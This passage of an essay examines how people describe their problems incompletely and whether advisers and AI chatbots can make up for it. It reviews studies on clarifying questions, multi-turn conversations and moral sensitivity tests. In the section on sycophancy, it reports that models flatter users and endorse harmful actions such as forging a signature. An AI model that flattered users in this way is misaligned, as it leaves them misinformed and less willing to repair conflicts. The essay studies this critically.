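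One objection is that people will tick almost anything that sounds sensible. Bond and colleagues answer that the participants were anonymous and had little reason to rate an aim highly just to look thorough. They also included an invented aim, mentoring other employees, in the internship students' rating task, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that the students rated aims carefully, but not that they ticked them carefully, because the invented aim was not on the master list. The list may have persuaded them to adopt some of the "missed" aims.

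The matching probably made participants' own lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers.

Keeney had found a similar pattern at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, where he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on the aims of its new software company. Together they named 39 specific aims, but the average executive named only 14, or 36 per cent. The managers later agreed as a group that the combined list expressed what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because an executive may accept a colleague's aim without having held it before.

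Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that missing aims led to worse decisions, but they cite research by Paul Nutt, who found that organisations decided better when they used a wider set of criteria. Aims also help people think of options. If Joyce had listed her father's control over his own day as an aim, she might have started looking for a sheltered flat.

These results cast some doubt on the premise that poor descriptions come from a lack of practical perception. The participants were capable people who knew a lot about the decision, and the executives ran companies. If they leave out half of their aims, such omissions are normal, and the people who most need advice may not leave out many more. None of the studies compared perceptive people with unperceptive ones, so they do not show whether unperceptive people omit more.

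### Why a short list looks complete

People also tend not to notice how much a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with three of the main branches missing. If they had allowed for the gaps, they would have counted the failures from those three branches under "all other problems".

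*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, reports the results. The 93 students who saw the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". The 29 who saw no branches for the starting system, the ignition or mischief put 14.0 per cent there, when the first group's estimates implied 46.8. Another 26, who saw no branches for the battery, fuel or engine, put 22.7 per cent there instead of 61.1. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, putting 21.5 per cent under "other" when their colleagues' estimates implied 44.1.

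Experience may help more than this suggests. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. Participants may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew a diagram with three causes had chosen the main ones, although the instructions warned them that the diagram probably didn't cover everything.

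Advisers are likewise likely to assume that an advisee's list is complete. When Fred writes that he can stay or separate, he seems to have considered his options and found only two. Neither he nor his adviser thinks of a trial year apart. The experiments concerned causes rather than options, but an adviser who sees a list of two options probably has even less reason to suspect a gap than someone looking at a diagram with a branch for everything else.

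### Recognising what one could not produce

The students who missed half of their aims could pick out the missing ones as soon as they saw them. Polanyi's witnesses similarly put together a face from pictures after failing to describe it. A person can recognise an aim just by judging somebody else's suggestion, without searching her memory for something she can't yet identify, as she would have to do to produce the aim herself. An adviser who knows what people in Joyce's position usually care about can therefore suggest aims to Joyce without knowing much about her.

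Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people overlook some of their own aims. They asked students to list their aims in choosing a poster, showed them the aims they had missed, and asked why they had missed them. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough. Only 6 per cent said they couldn't put their aims into words.

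In one experiment, seeing a few examples did not help business students list their aims. Students who saw four sample aims before writing their own lists later ticked an average of 10.8 aims that they had not listed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. Bond and colleagues suspect that the samples kept students' attention on similar aims. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have worked better.

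In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 aims for an internship and then had a second chance. Students who were asked only to review their lists added 0.55 aims on average. Those who first read that people usually list fewer than half of their important aims added 2.77, and those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. Overall, participants rated the added aims as highly as the original ones. People can therefore name more aims than they first offer if they believe some are missing. But even after successful prompts, a template of about 30 aims brought out many more.

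Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list before looking at anyone else's. This advice matters for chatbots, which can suggest 30 aims for almost any decision in seconds. A chatbot that suggests three or four aims at the start may have the same effect as the samples. A long list given after the advisee has made her own attempt would be closer to the template.

Recognition has limits too. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, participants often failed to pick out the right condition even after it had appeared in the chatbot's replies. Suggesting possibilities should work better for aims than for diagnoses, because a student can tell whether she wants to live near her family by asking herself, while a patient cannot find out that way whether she has gallstones. Options should fall somewhere in between. Fred may see at once that a trial year appeals to him, but he needs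 to know more before he can tell whether it would work.

### Suggestions that are closed to the advisee

An outsider may suggest something the advisee cannot do, for reasons only the advisee knows. For example, Fred and his partner may have tried living apart five years ago, and the partner may have refused ever to do it again. A trial year apart would then not be an option for Fred, even though it would be an excellent idea for many couples.

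Suppose the trial year is worth 80 to Fred if the partner agrees to it, but only 20 if he arranges it and the partner refuses, while separating is worth 55. If the chance of agreement is one in two, arranging the year without checking is worth 50 on average, which is less than separating. The chance would have to be above about 58 per cent for going ahead unchecked to be better. But if Fred can find out first, he gets 80 when the partner agrees and can fall back on 55 when the partner doesn't, an average of 67.5. When checking is reliable and has no downside, an option is worth suggesting even if it will probably turn out to be unavailable.

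Fred checks the suggestion against knowledge that the adviser lacks, though he may need very little skill to do so. If he says "We tried that and it was awful," he rules out the suggestion and tells the adviser something new. The method fails if Fred assumes that his partner would refuse and never asks, just as Jane might turn back from a creek she could have crossed.

It also fails when the advisee won't give the reason. Joyce's adviser might suggest that her father use his savings to pay for a carer every morning. The savings are £6,000 short because of her debt, so she says only that it wouldn't work. The adviser may conclude that her father dislikes having strangers in the house, and then suggest a sheltered flat, which he couldn't afford either.

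## How an adviser can make up for a poor description

An adviser can make up for a poor description with background knowledge, questions or observation, though each requires different things from the advisee and can miss different information. An adviser who has helped many families with elderly parents could suggest a sheltered flat to Joyce without knowing about her debt. The adviser could also ask Joyce how she would pay for it, or visit her father and see how loosely his clothes hang.

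### Knowledge of similar cases

An adviser needs the least from the advisee when she uses background knowledge, because the advisee only has to say enough for her to recognise the sort of problem. The adviser who tells all 100 workers to report their colleagues relies almost entirely on this knowledge. She has learned from earlier cases that about 70 in 100 such colleagues are careless. She may also know how her advice tends to go wrong in the other cases, and add a rule of thumb, such as to consider illness when somebody's work suddenly gets worse.

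This remedy fails when a case is unusual in a way the message doesn't show. The adviser's experience then leads her to give the workers with ill colleagues the wrong answer, perhaps confidently. She also fills gaps in the description with what usually happens, so the advisee cannot easily tell which parts of the answer come from his own account and which from other people's cases.

Large language models can draw on a great deal of general knowledge to fill such gaps. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short questions about social situations that the available evidence could not settle. In one, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, but nothing explicit had happened. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Only nine of the 72 replies left the uncertainty open. In 29, the model settled on one account of what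 had happened or what the other person meant. In 63, it recommended an action that, in the researchers' judgement, assumed one interpretation.

The last figure probably overstates the fault. One researcher coded the replies, using a strict standard. In one case a friend had not repaid a debt, and Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues count this as treating the matter as mere awkwardness, but a conversation would be sensible whether the friend had forgotten the money or was avoiding the subject. The 29 replies that explained what the other person meant are harder to defend.

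Knowing about many cases should also lead an adviser to treat different cases differently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit. Of the human replies that readers had favoured, 46.2 per cent mainly offered reassurance, while the others challenged the writer or gave practical help. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share that mainly offered reassurance was between 91.3 and 99.8 per cent. Another language model sorted the replies, and the human ones were not necessarily better advice. Still, an adviser who reassures nearly everybody makes little use of even a good description.

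### Asking for what is missing

Suppose the adviser asks every worker whether anything has changed recently in her colleague's life. Without this question, 15 of the 30 workers with an ill colleague mentioned a sign of illness, and the ceiling was 85 right answers out of 100. When asked, 24 of the 30 mention one. If none of the 70 workers with a careless colleague mentions such a sign, the adviser can tell the 24 to talk first and the other 76 to report. This advice is right for the 24 and for 70 of the 76, so the ceiling rises to 94.

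The nine extra workers had seen the signs all along but had not connected them with the mistakes. They still don't need to make that connection to answer the question. Answering takes less skill than volunteering the right fact, because to volunteer it a worker has to search everything she knows about her colleague and judge which parts bear on her decision, whereas to answer she only has to recall what she was asked about.

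A vaguer question might not help. Suppose the adviser asks whether the colleague has seemed tired, and nine more workers with ill colleagues say yes, but so do 14 with careless ones. The best advice for these 23 workers is still to report, which is right for 14 of them, so the ceiling stays at 85. If k workers with careless colleagues say yes, the question raises the ceiling by 9 − k when k is less than nine, and doesn't raise it otherwise.

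An adviser needs perception to choose the right question. When a message is about parcels sent to the wrong addresses, she is unlikely to ask about somebody's private life unless she suspects that the answer might matter. The worker's willingness to answer doesn't help if she doesn't ask.

Questions also take time. The adviser has to ask her question of all 85 workers who mentioned no sign in order to correct nine answers, and in a real conversation she would have several other possibilities to check. Six workers still get the wrong advice, because no question can bring out something they never noticed. The adviser could ask these six to watch their colleagues for a week and write again. Joyce's case is different because she knows about the debt but may refuse to talk about money.

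### How doctors take a history

Doctors rely partly on routine questions, so they don't have to work out what to ask each patient. When a patient complains of stomach pain, the doctor asks where it is, when it began, how bad it gets, whether it spreads and what makes it better or worse. A medical student can ask these questions before she knows what the answers mean, because earlier doctors found out which facts matter. The participant in the Oxford chatbot trial who left out the place, severity and frequency of the gallstone pain could have supplied all three in a minute if asked.

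A small change in the wording of a doctor's question can decide whether a patient mentions a concern. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care*, studied patients who had more than one worry but might mention only one to the doctor. Some family doctors asked whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address, and others asked about "something else". About 53 per cent of patients with further concerns said yes to "anything", compared with 90 per cent for "something". Asking about "something else" removed 78 per cent of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unmet, while asking about "anything else" did not clearly reduce them. The patients already knew their other worries and could have raised them unprompted, so changing one word in the question helped make up for their incomplete descriptions.

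Routine questions don't cover everything an adviser needs to ask. If a patient says that her headaches began in March, a good doctor asks what happened in March, though no standard list includes that question. Personal and moral problems vary more than stomach pains, and advisers have no agreed list of questions for them. But a few questions suit almost any quarrel, such as what the other person would say about it, how long it has been going on and what the advisee has already tried. An adviser with no special perception could ask everyone these questions, and the answers would sometimes reveal what the advisee had left out because of her role in the quarrel.

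### Whether language models ask

*ClarifyDelphi*, by Pyatkin and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to build a system that asks moral questions. The researchers gave it short descriptions of acts, such as lying to a friend, and trained it to prefer questions whose possible answers would lead to different moral judgements. Asking why the person lied is more useful than asking the friend's name, because the reason may change the judgement.

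*MediQ*, by Li and colleagues (2024), turned medical exam questions into conversations in which a model began with only part of the case and could question a simulated patient. Deciding when to ask proved to be a separate problem from knowing medicine. Simply telling models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse, but adding a step in which the model estimated whether it had enough information to answer raised accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The results were still poorer than when the model had the full case from the start.

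Models do better when somebody tells them to look for gaps. Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people what further information might bear on 12 published moral cases. When 590 members of the public compared the answers, they preferred those of four models to the lay people's. The other two models did about as well as the lay people. But an ordinary advisee asks what to do, not what her message lacks.

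In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as one that asked who was president without giving a year. When ten older models were asked whether each question was ambiguous, most identified the ambiguous ones fairly often, and many did so in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. When the models were just asked the questions themselves, none requested clarification in more than about 5 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Su and Cardie think this is because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, which teaches models to answer without showing uncertainty. However, the recognition rates may overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, since many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

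Requests for advice show a similar reluctance. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, collected 16,447 opening messages in which people asked chatbots, in English, for advice on subjects other than health. They sorted the messages statistically into six styles. The table gives the results for three.

| Style of message | Messages | Replies with a direct answer | Replies with a clarifying question |
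|---|---|---|---|
| Middling in most respects | 2,418 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Vague, about the writer's own situation | 2,778 | 44% | 11.9% |
| Long but with little information | 1,852 | 19% | 8.1% |

People who wrote vaguely about themselves got slightly more questions than the middling group (8.1 against 6.7 per cent), but the difference could have been due to chance once Baek and colleagues had allowed for topic, length and model. Those who wrote at length but said little mostly got neither an answer nor a question. A good adviser would find an important fact that a rambling message happened to include, but these models do not seem to have replied as if they were looking for one, so including it by accident may not help.

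Only 59 per cent of the long messages contained a question mark, so some may not have been requests, but the pattern was at least as strong among those with one. The comparison cannot show that the style caused the reply, because people with different problems may write differently. Baek and colleagues point out that a company could detect such messages fairly well from a single measure of how specific they are, and have its chatbot ask a question first.

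The newest models ask clarifying questions more often, but many of their questions don't address what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements.

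The answers also caused problems. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. All four attempts failed. Real people may also make up an answer when an adviser asks about something they have never considered, and an adviser who cannot check the answer will treat it as fact.

Users can tell a chatbot to ask them questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to question the user as an expert would, and to offer advice only once it has the missing key facts. To use such a prompt, the worker would have to suspect that her description was incomplete, but she would not need any idea what was missing.

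### When the facts arrive bit by bit

A good question helps only if the adviser then uses the answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether 15 models could do this on six kinds of task, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems. They split each task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will give three hours instead of the correct five.

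In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored about 90 per cent on average when they were given the whole task at once, and 65 per cent when they were given it in pieces over several messages. Rewording explained little of the drop, because models did almost as well when the same pieces came as a list in one message as they did with the original task. Their best attempts became only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then hold on to their guesses. In a further test with two models, the problem appeared even when the task was split over just two messages.

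On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the pieces of information one at a time, 76.6 when the user also repeated them all at the end, and 90.9 when they came in a single message. So someone who has answered a chatbot's questions may get better advice if she starts a new conversation and puts all the facts in her first message. This takes no extra perception, because she already knows from the questions what to include.

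No real person took part in these conversations, and none of the tasks was a request for advice. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed by the end. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, and report that a method that targets this mismatch recovers much of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports different causes for different systems, based on 750 questions that the systems had to answer from documents. Some systems lost much of their accuracy when the question was rewritten as a set of conversational clues, even in one message, while others found the right evidence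 over several messages but failed to combine it.

Later work suggests that the problem persists in stronger models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes keep relying on a statement after it no longer applies. If the worker calls her colleague lazy and takes it back two messages later, the model may still advise her as if he were lazy. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses the questions that real patients asked in sequence, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on later ones. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence than a drop on the same task would be. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7 per cent on opening requests to 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up, and warns that its scoring method may account for part of the decline.

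### An adviser who takes the advisee's side

An adviser may not want to look for what a description leaves out. Researchers use the word sycophancy for the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also endorsed 47 per cent of 6,560 harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

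Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models told the writer otherwise in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder repeats one example, in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

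The readers had also heard only the writer's side, but they found fault with it using facts the writer had supplied. In these cases the description was good enough for criticism, at least by the readers' standards, so missing information does not explain the models' failure.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair matters. The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the others.

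| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly affected these two ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

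The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. Participants also reported their intentions straight after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

A flattering adviser leaves a bad description uncorrected. Suppose a man asks how to stop his wife nagging him about his drinking. If the adviser agrees that nagging is exhausting and helps him draft a firm reply, asking how much he drinks would seem out of place, because it would cast doubt on the account the adviser has just accepted. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often than critical ones, so he gets little to remind him of what his wife has said. He leaves more certain of his version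 and less likely to check it. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example came to see her daughter-in-law differently because she suspected herself of jealousy, and a flattering adviser might have talked her out of that suspicion.

The advisee is also unlikely to notice the harm. Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, and were more willing to return to the adviser. Companies that train their models on such ratings would reinforce the flattery.

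However, people do not want only agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that argued from the value they ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what that value seemed to favour, picking it 40 per cent of the time. For example, this adviser might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because it would pay for better care for the children. The participants were not defending their own side in a dispute, and a questionnaire about values may not have shown which decision they really leaned towards. Still, an adviser may be able to contradict an advisee without driving her away, as long as the advice starts from what she cares about.

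Newer models still flatter users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 of them continue real conversations and checked the replies for a flattering tone and other faults. Even the best, Grok 4.7, showed at least one fault in 39 per cent of the conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 flattered far more often in longer conversations than in opening replies, though Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have narrowed this gap. Testing only first replies would have missed most of this change.

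### What an adviser can see for herself

If the worker let an adviser spend a day in the office, she would hardly need to describe anything. But the adviser would then have to do nearly all the noticing. An adviser who is bad at recognizing illness could watch the colleague all day and conclude that he was slow.

A study of medical diagnosis gives a rough idea of how much observation adds to conversation. Hampton and colleagues (1975) followed 80 new patients at hospital clinics. In 66 cases, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one. The physical examination changed the diagnosis in seven cases, and laboratory tests changed it in another seven. These doctors were skilled questioners, so observation might add much more when the questioner is unskilled.

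Friends have usually observed the advisee, and sometimes the other people involved, for years. A friend who has known Joyce's father since he was 50 can tell that his speech has changed. She may also know that Joyce panics easily, or have heard the brother's version of events. But much of what friends know about a marriage or a family comes from one member of it, so they may have picked up that person's bias. They may also share the advisee's misperceptions, as at the firm where everyone mistakes tiredness for laziness. Joyce may also find it harder to tell a friend than a stranger that she is in debt.

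Some people cannot describe their circumstances at all because they have little or no speech. A carer who knows them well can often speak for them. One person may rub his ear when he is in pain, while another does so when he is pleased, and only someone who has spent time with both can tell the difference. Some services therefore ask carers to record how a person looks, sounds and moves when content and when distressed, using forms such as the Disability Distress Assessment Tool. A doctor who has never met the patient can then compare the patient's behaviour with the record. The record conveys part of what the carer has learned to notice, much as the police pictures helped Polanyi's witnesses convey faces they could not describe.

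Carers can report distress better than they can report what somebody would choose. Their guesses about a person who cannot confirm them are hard to check, but researchers have tested people who speak for patients able to answer for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. There is little reason to expect carers to do better for someone who has never been able to state a preference. A carer may also be exhausted, and may sincerely confuse what would be easier for her with what the person wants.

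AI systems can now draw on more than the current message. A chatbot with a memory might have a note from May that Joyce's father had skipped lunch again, and one from July that he needed a new hole in his belt. Together these notes suggest that he has lost weight, which Joyce missed. But such a memory consists largely of the user's earlier descriptions. If Joyce has complained for a year that her father is stubborn, the system's year of evidence for his stubbornness comes entirely from her.

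The system must also find the right memory at the right time. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal agents keep using stored evidence correctly as a conversation gets longer. GPT-5 used it correctly at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's retention rate fell to 73.9 per cent. Joyce's case could be harder than looking up a fact she had named, because a question about living alone doesn't mention lunch or belts.

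Documents avoid some of the errors of memory. If the worker uploaded a log of the wrongly addressed parcels, it might show that all the mistakes began within one week in March, which she hadn't realized. An email gives the other person's exact words instead of her summary of them. But she still chooses which documents to share, and they contain only what someone wrote down.

Models may also give documents too much weight. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) describes a dispute between a student and a professor in which one had bruises and a medical report, and the other had a fracture but no report. When Claude and Qwen offered protection to only one of them, they chose the one with the report, whether that was the student or the professor. Although a medical report is good evidence of an injury, it is a poor reason to overlook a worse one. People who keep good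 records may therefore get more help than people who are worse off but lack them.

A camera can record details that nobody has put into words, such as the father's loose clothes or the colleague's hand on the desk. These details help only if the system picks them out from the rest of the picture, and researchers have begun to test whether systems can do this with video. A camera that is always on also films people who never asked for advice and may not have agreed to be filmed. It misses anything that happened out of view or before it started recording. It could film the colleague every day for a month without showing that he had told his manager about his illness and asked her to keep it private.

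## Whether AI systems pick out what matters

A camera in the worker's office might film her colleague holding on to the desk, but an AI system analysing the footage would still have to pick out that moment from hours of typing and phone calls. Most moral tests of AI don't measure this ability, because they use short written cases whose writers have already chosen the details.

### Why most tests begin from prepared cases

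Researchers use written cases because they can give the same case to ten models and a thousand people, and can change one detail in a minute. But the writing makes the moral features easy to find, and Kilov and colleagues describe five ways this happens. Writers keep only the details of obvious moral importance, choose words such as "steal" or "save", present a dilemma that ends in a question, and cut distractions such as the weather. Readers also normally assume that people mention things for a reason.

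In one published case, Emma, who reviews technology for a large following, finds that a company's new product is poor and may harm its users. She has to decide whether to criticise it publicly or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company. A real reviewer might have noticed thirty other things about the device besides the fact that it got rather warm. To describe her situation as the case does, she would already have worked out that the heat was dangerous, recognised her conflict of interest, and reduced her options to two.

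Letters to advice columns have much the same advantage. *The AI Ethicist: Fact or Fiction?* (2023), by Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, to compare GPT-4's advice with that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. People recruited online, Wharton MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated how useful the advice was, and the ratings showed no significant difference between the two. When the raters had to choose one, the people recruited online picked GPT-4's advice 60 per cent of the time, while the other two groups had no significant preference. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared the same column with GPT-4o. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful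 and correct.

The models did well, but they were responding to letters whose writers had already noticed a problem, selected the facts and usually asked a question. The newspaper had also chosen these letters for publication. The raters knew only what was in the letters. If a writer had left out a colleague's illness, neither Appiah nor GPT-4 could have known about it, and the raters would have had no reason to mark either of them down.

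### Twelve familiar cases and twelve new ones

Kilov and colleagues tried to test the selection of relevant features separately from the rest of moral reasoning. They gave six models and a group of lay people five tasks: identify a case's morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 published cases, including Emma's. For each case, the researchers paired answers from two sources, either two AI systems or an AI system and the lay people, and asked members of the public which answer was better on each of the five tasks. Each of the 590 judges compared five pairs. The second experiment used 12 new cases, which could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant details. They also collected answers from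 professional philosophers, and 586 judges compared the answers.

The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. It gives each system a score β relative to the lay answers, and the system's expected chance of beating them is 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features in the published cases, so it would win about 58 per cent of such comparisons. The table converts the other significant scores in the same way.

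| Model | Expected wins against lay answers, published cases | Expected wins against lay answers, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the new cases, Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the lay people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the lay people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The models were therefore weak mostly in the early steps, as one would expect if prepared cases had let them skip those steps. The philosophers did no better or worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

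There were only twelve cases, and each system answered each case once, so a few unlucky answers could change a model's score. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of them sided with the majority on each comparison, but the average would be about 64 per cent if eight or nine judges chose at random.

The lay answers were also better than ordinary, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several people's answers to each case. If a model were exactly as good as the people, and everyone could rank the answers perfectly, the model would beat the best of five human answers only one time in six, or about 17 per cent of the time. Real judges are much less exact, which makes the model's disadvantage smaller, but Claude's 41 per cent still doesn't show that it was worse than a typical person.

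This selection cannot explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, since the researchers chose the lay answers in much the same way in both. But they changed the cases in several ways at once. The drop may have been due to the irrelevant details, the missing moral language, or the use of new cases. The lay people may also have written better answers the second time. To test whether irrelevant details were responsible, a researcher would have to add them to a case and change nothing else.

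### Distractions that change the verdict

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral question. For example, a story about a foul smell might be followed by the word "Later" and then a choice between helping a hit-and-run victim and ignoring them.

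Researchers tested four models on three sets of cases: short choices between two actions, everyday acts to judge as good, acceptable or wrong, and longer Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, and more critical of other people. Llama 3.2 3B shifted the most. In cases with a clearly better action, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of choosing that action by more than 30 per cent on average.

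Llama was an outlier, however, because pleasant and neutral stories also made it choose worse. Some of its drop must therefore have come from having any extra text at all. Three of the four models were very small by current standards, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant shift on the everyday acts or the Reddit posts. Pictures had weaker effects than stories in the two models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them, lowering the undistracted result by at most 1.14 per cent.

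Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to the stories. Letting them reason before answering reduced the stories' effect in the clear cases but did not remove it. In one written chain of reasoning, Qwen3-4B connected a story about an untidy roommate to the decision that followed and suggested that the user might be in a bad mood. It seems to have been predicting what a person in that mood would do instead of judging what the person ought to do.

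An adviser who made this mistake would serve people who include a lot of background poorly. If the worker began her message with a complaint about her train, a small model might judge her colleague more harshly. The study doesn't show whether the model would have missed the signs of his illness, because it recorded the models' choices and judgements, not which features they had noticed.

### A thousand cases with added noise

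Lazar's 2026 essay describes MORPH-1K, a much larger test of the features themselves, which Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues present in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them. The cases cover five kinds of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings that range from close relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

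Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They did so again after the researchers added noise: one of the 30 stories from the distractor study, irrelevant details within the case, or an unrelated conversation before it. If a model can tell what matters, its two lists should have much the same content.

Comparing the lists by hand would have taken far too long, and using another model as the judge would have assumed the very ability under test. The researchers instead used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. The cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the texts are, with 1 as the maximum. Each feature in one list, A, was matched with the most similar feature in the other, B, and the results averaged:

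S(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_{a ∈ A} max_{b ∈ B} cos(a, b)

The eight models' average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for their answers to pairs of unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content seems to have stayed much the same. A model with only half a billion parameters did far worse, sometimes scoring as low as unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

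The average similarity may still miss a small but important change. Suppose a model lists ten features of the worker's case, including that her colleague may be ill. After the researchers add noise, the model leaves out the illness and keeps the other nine. If those nine each have a similarity of 0.9 and the closest match for the illness has 0.6, the average is 0.87. That is higher than any of the eight models' averages, even though the model has left out the one feature that should change the advice.

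The cases were also easier in one respect than the 12 new cases from 2025. The researchers scored them with a dictionary of morally charged words, rejected those with too few of these words, and preferred the clearest examples of each moral concern. In the earlier study, they had removed such language. A model that can find a word like "betrayed" in a page of irrelevant detail may not be able to infer what matters from neutral facts, such as a colleague's Tuesday appointments.

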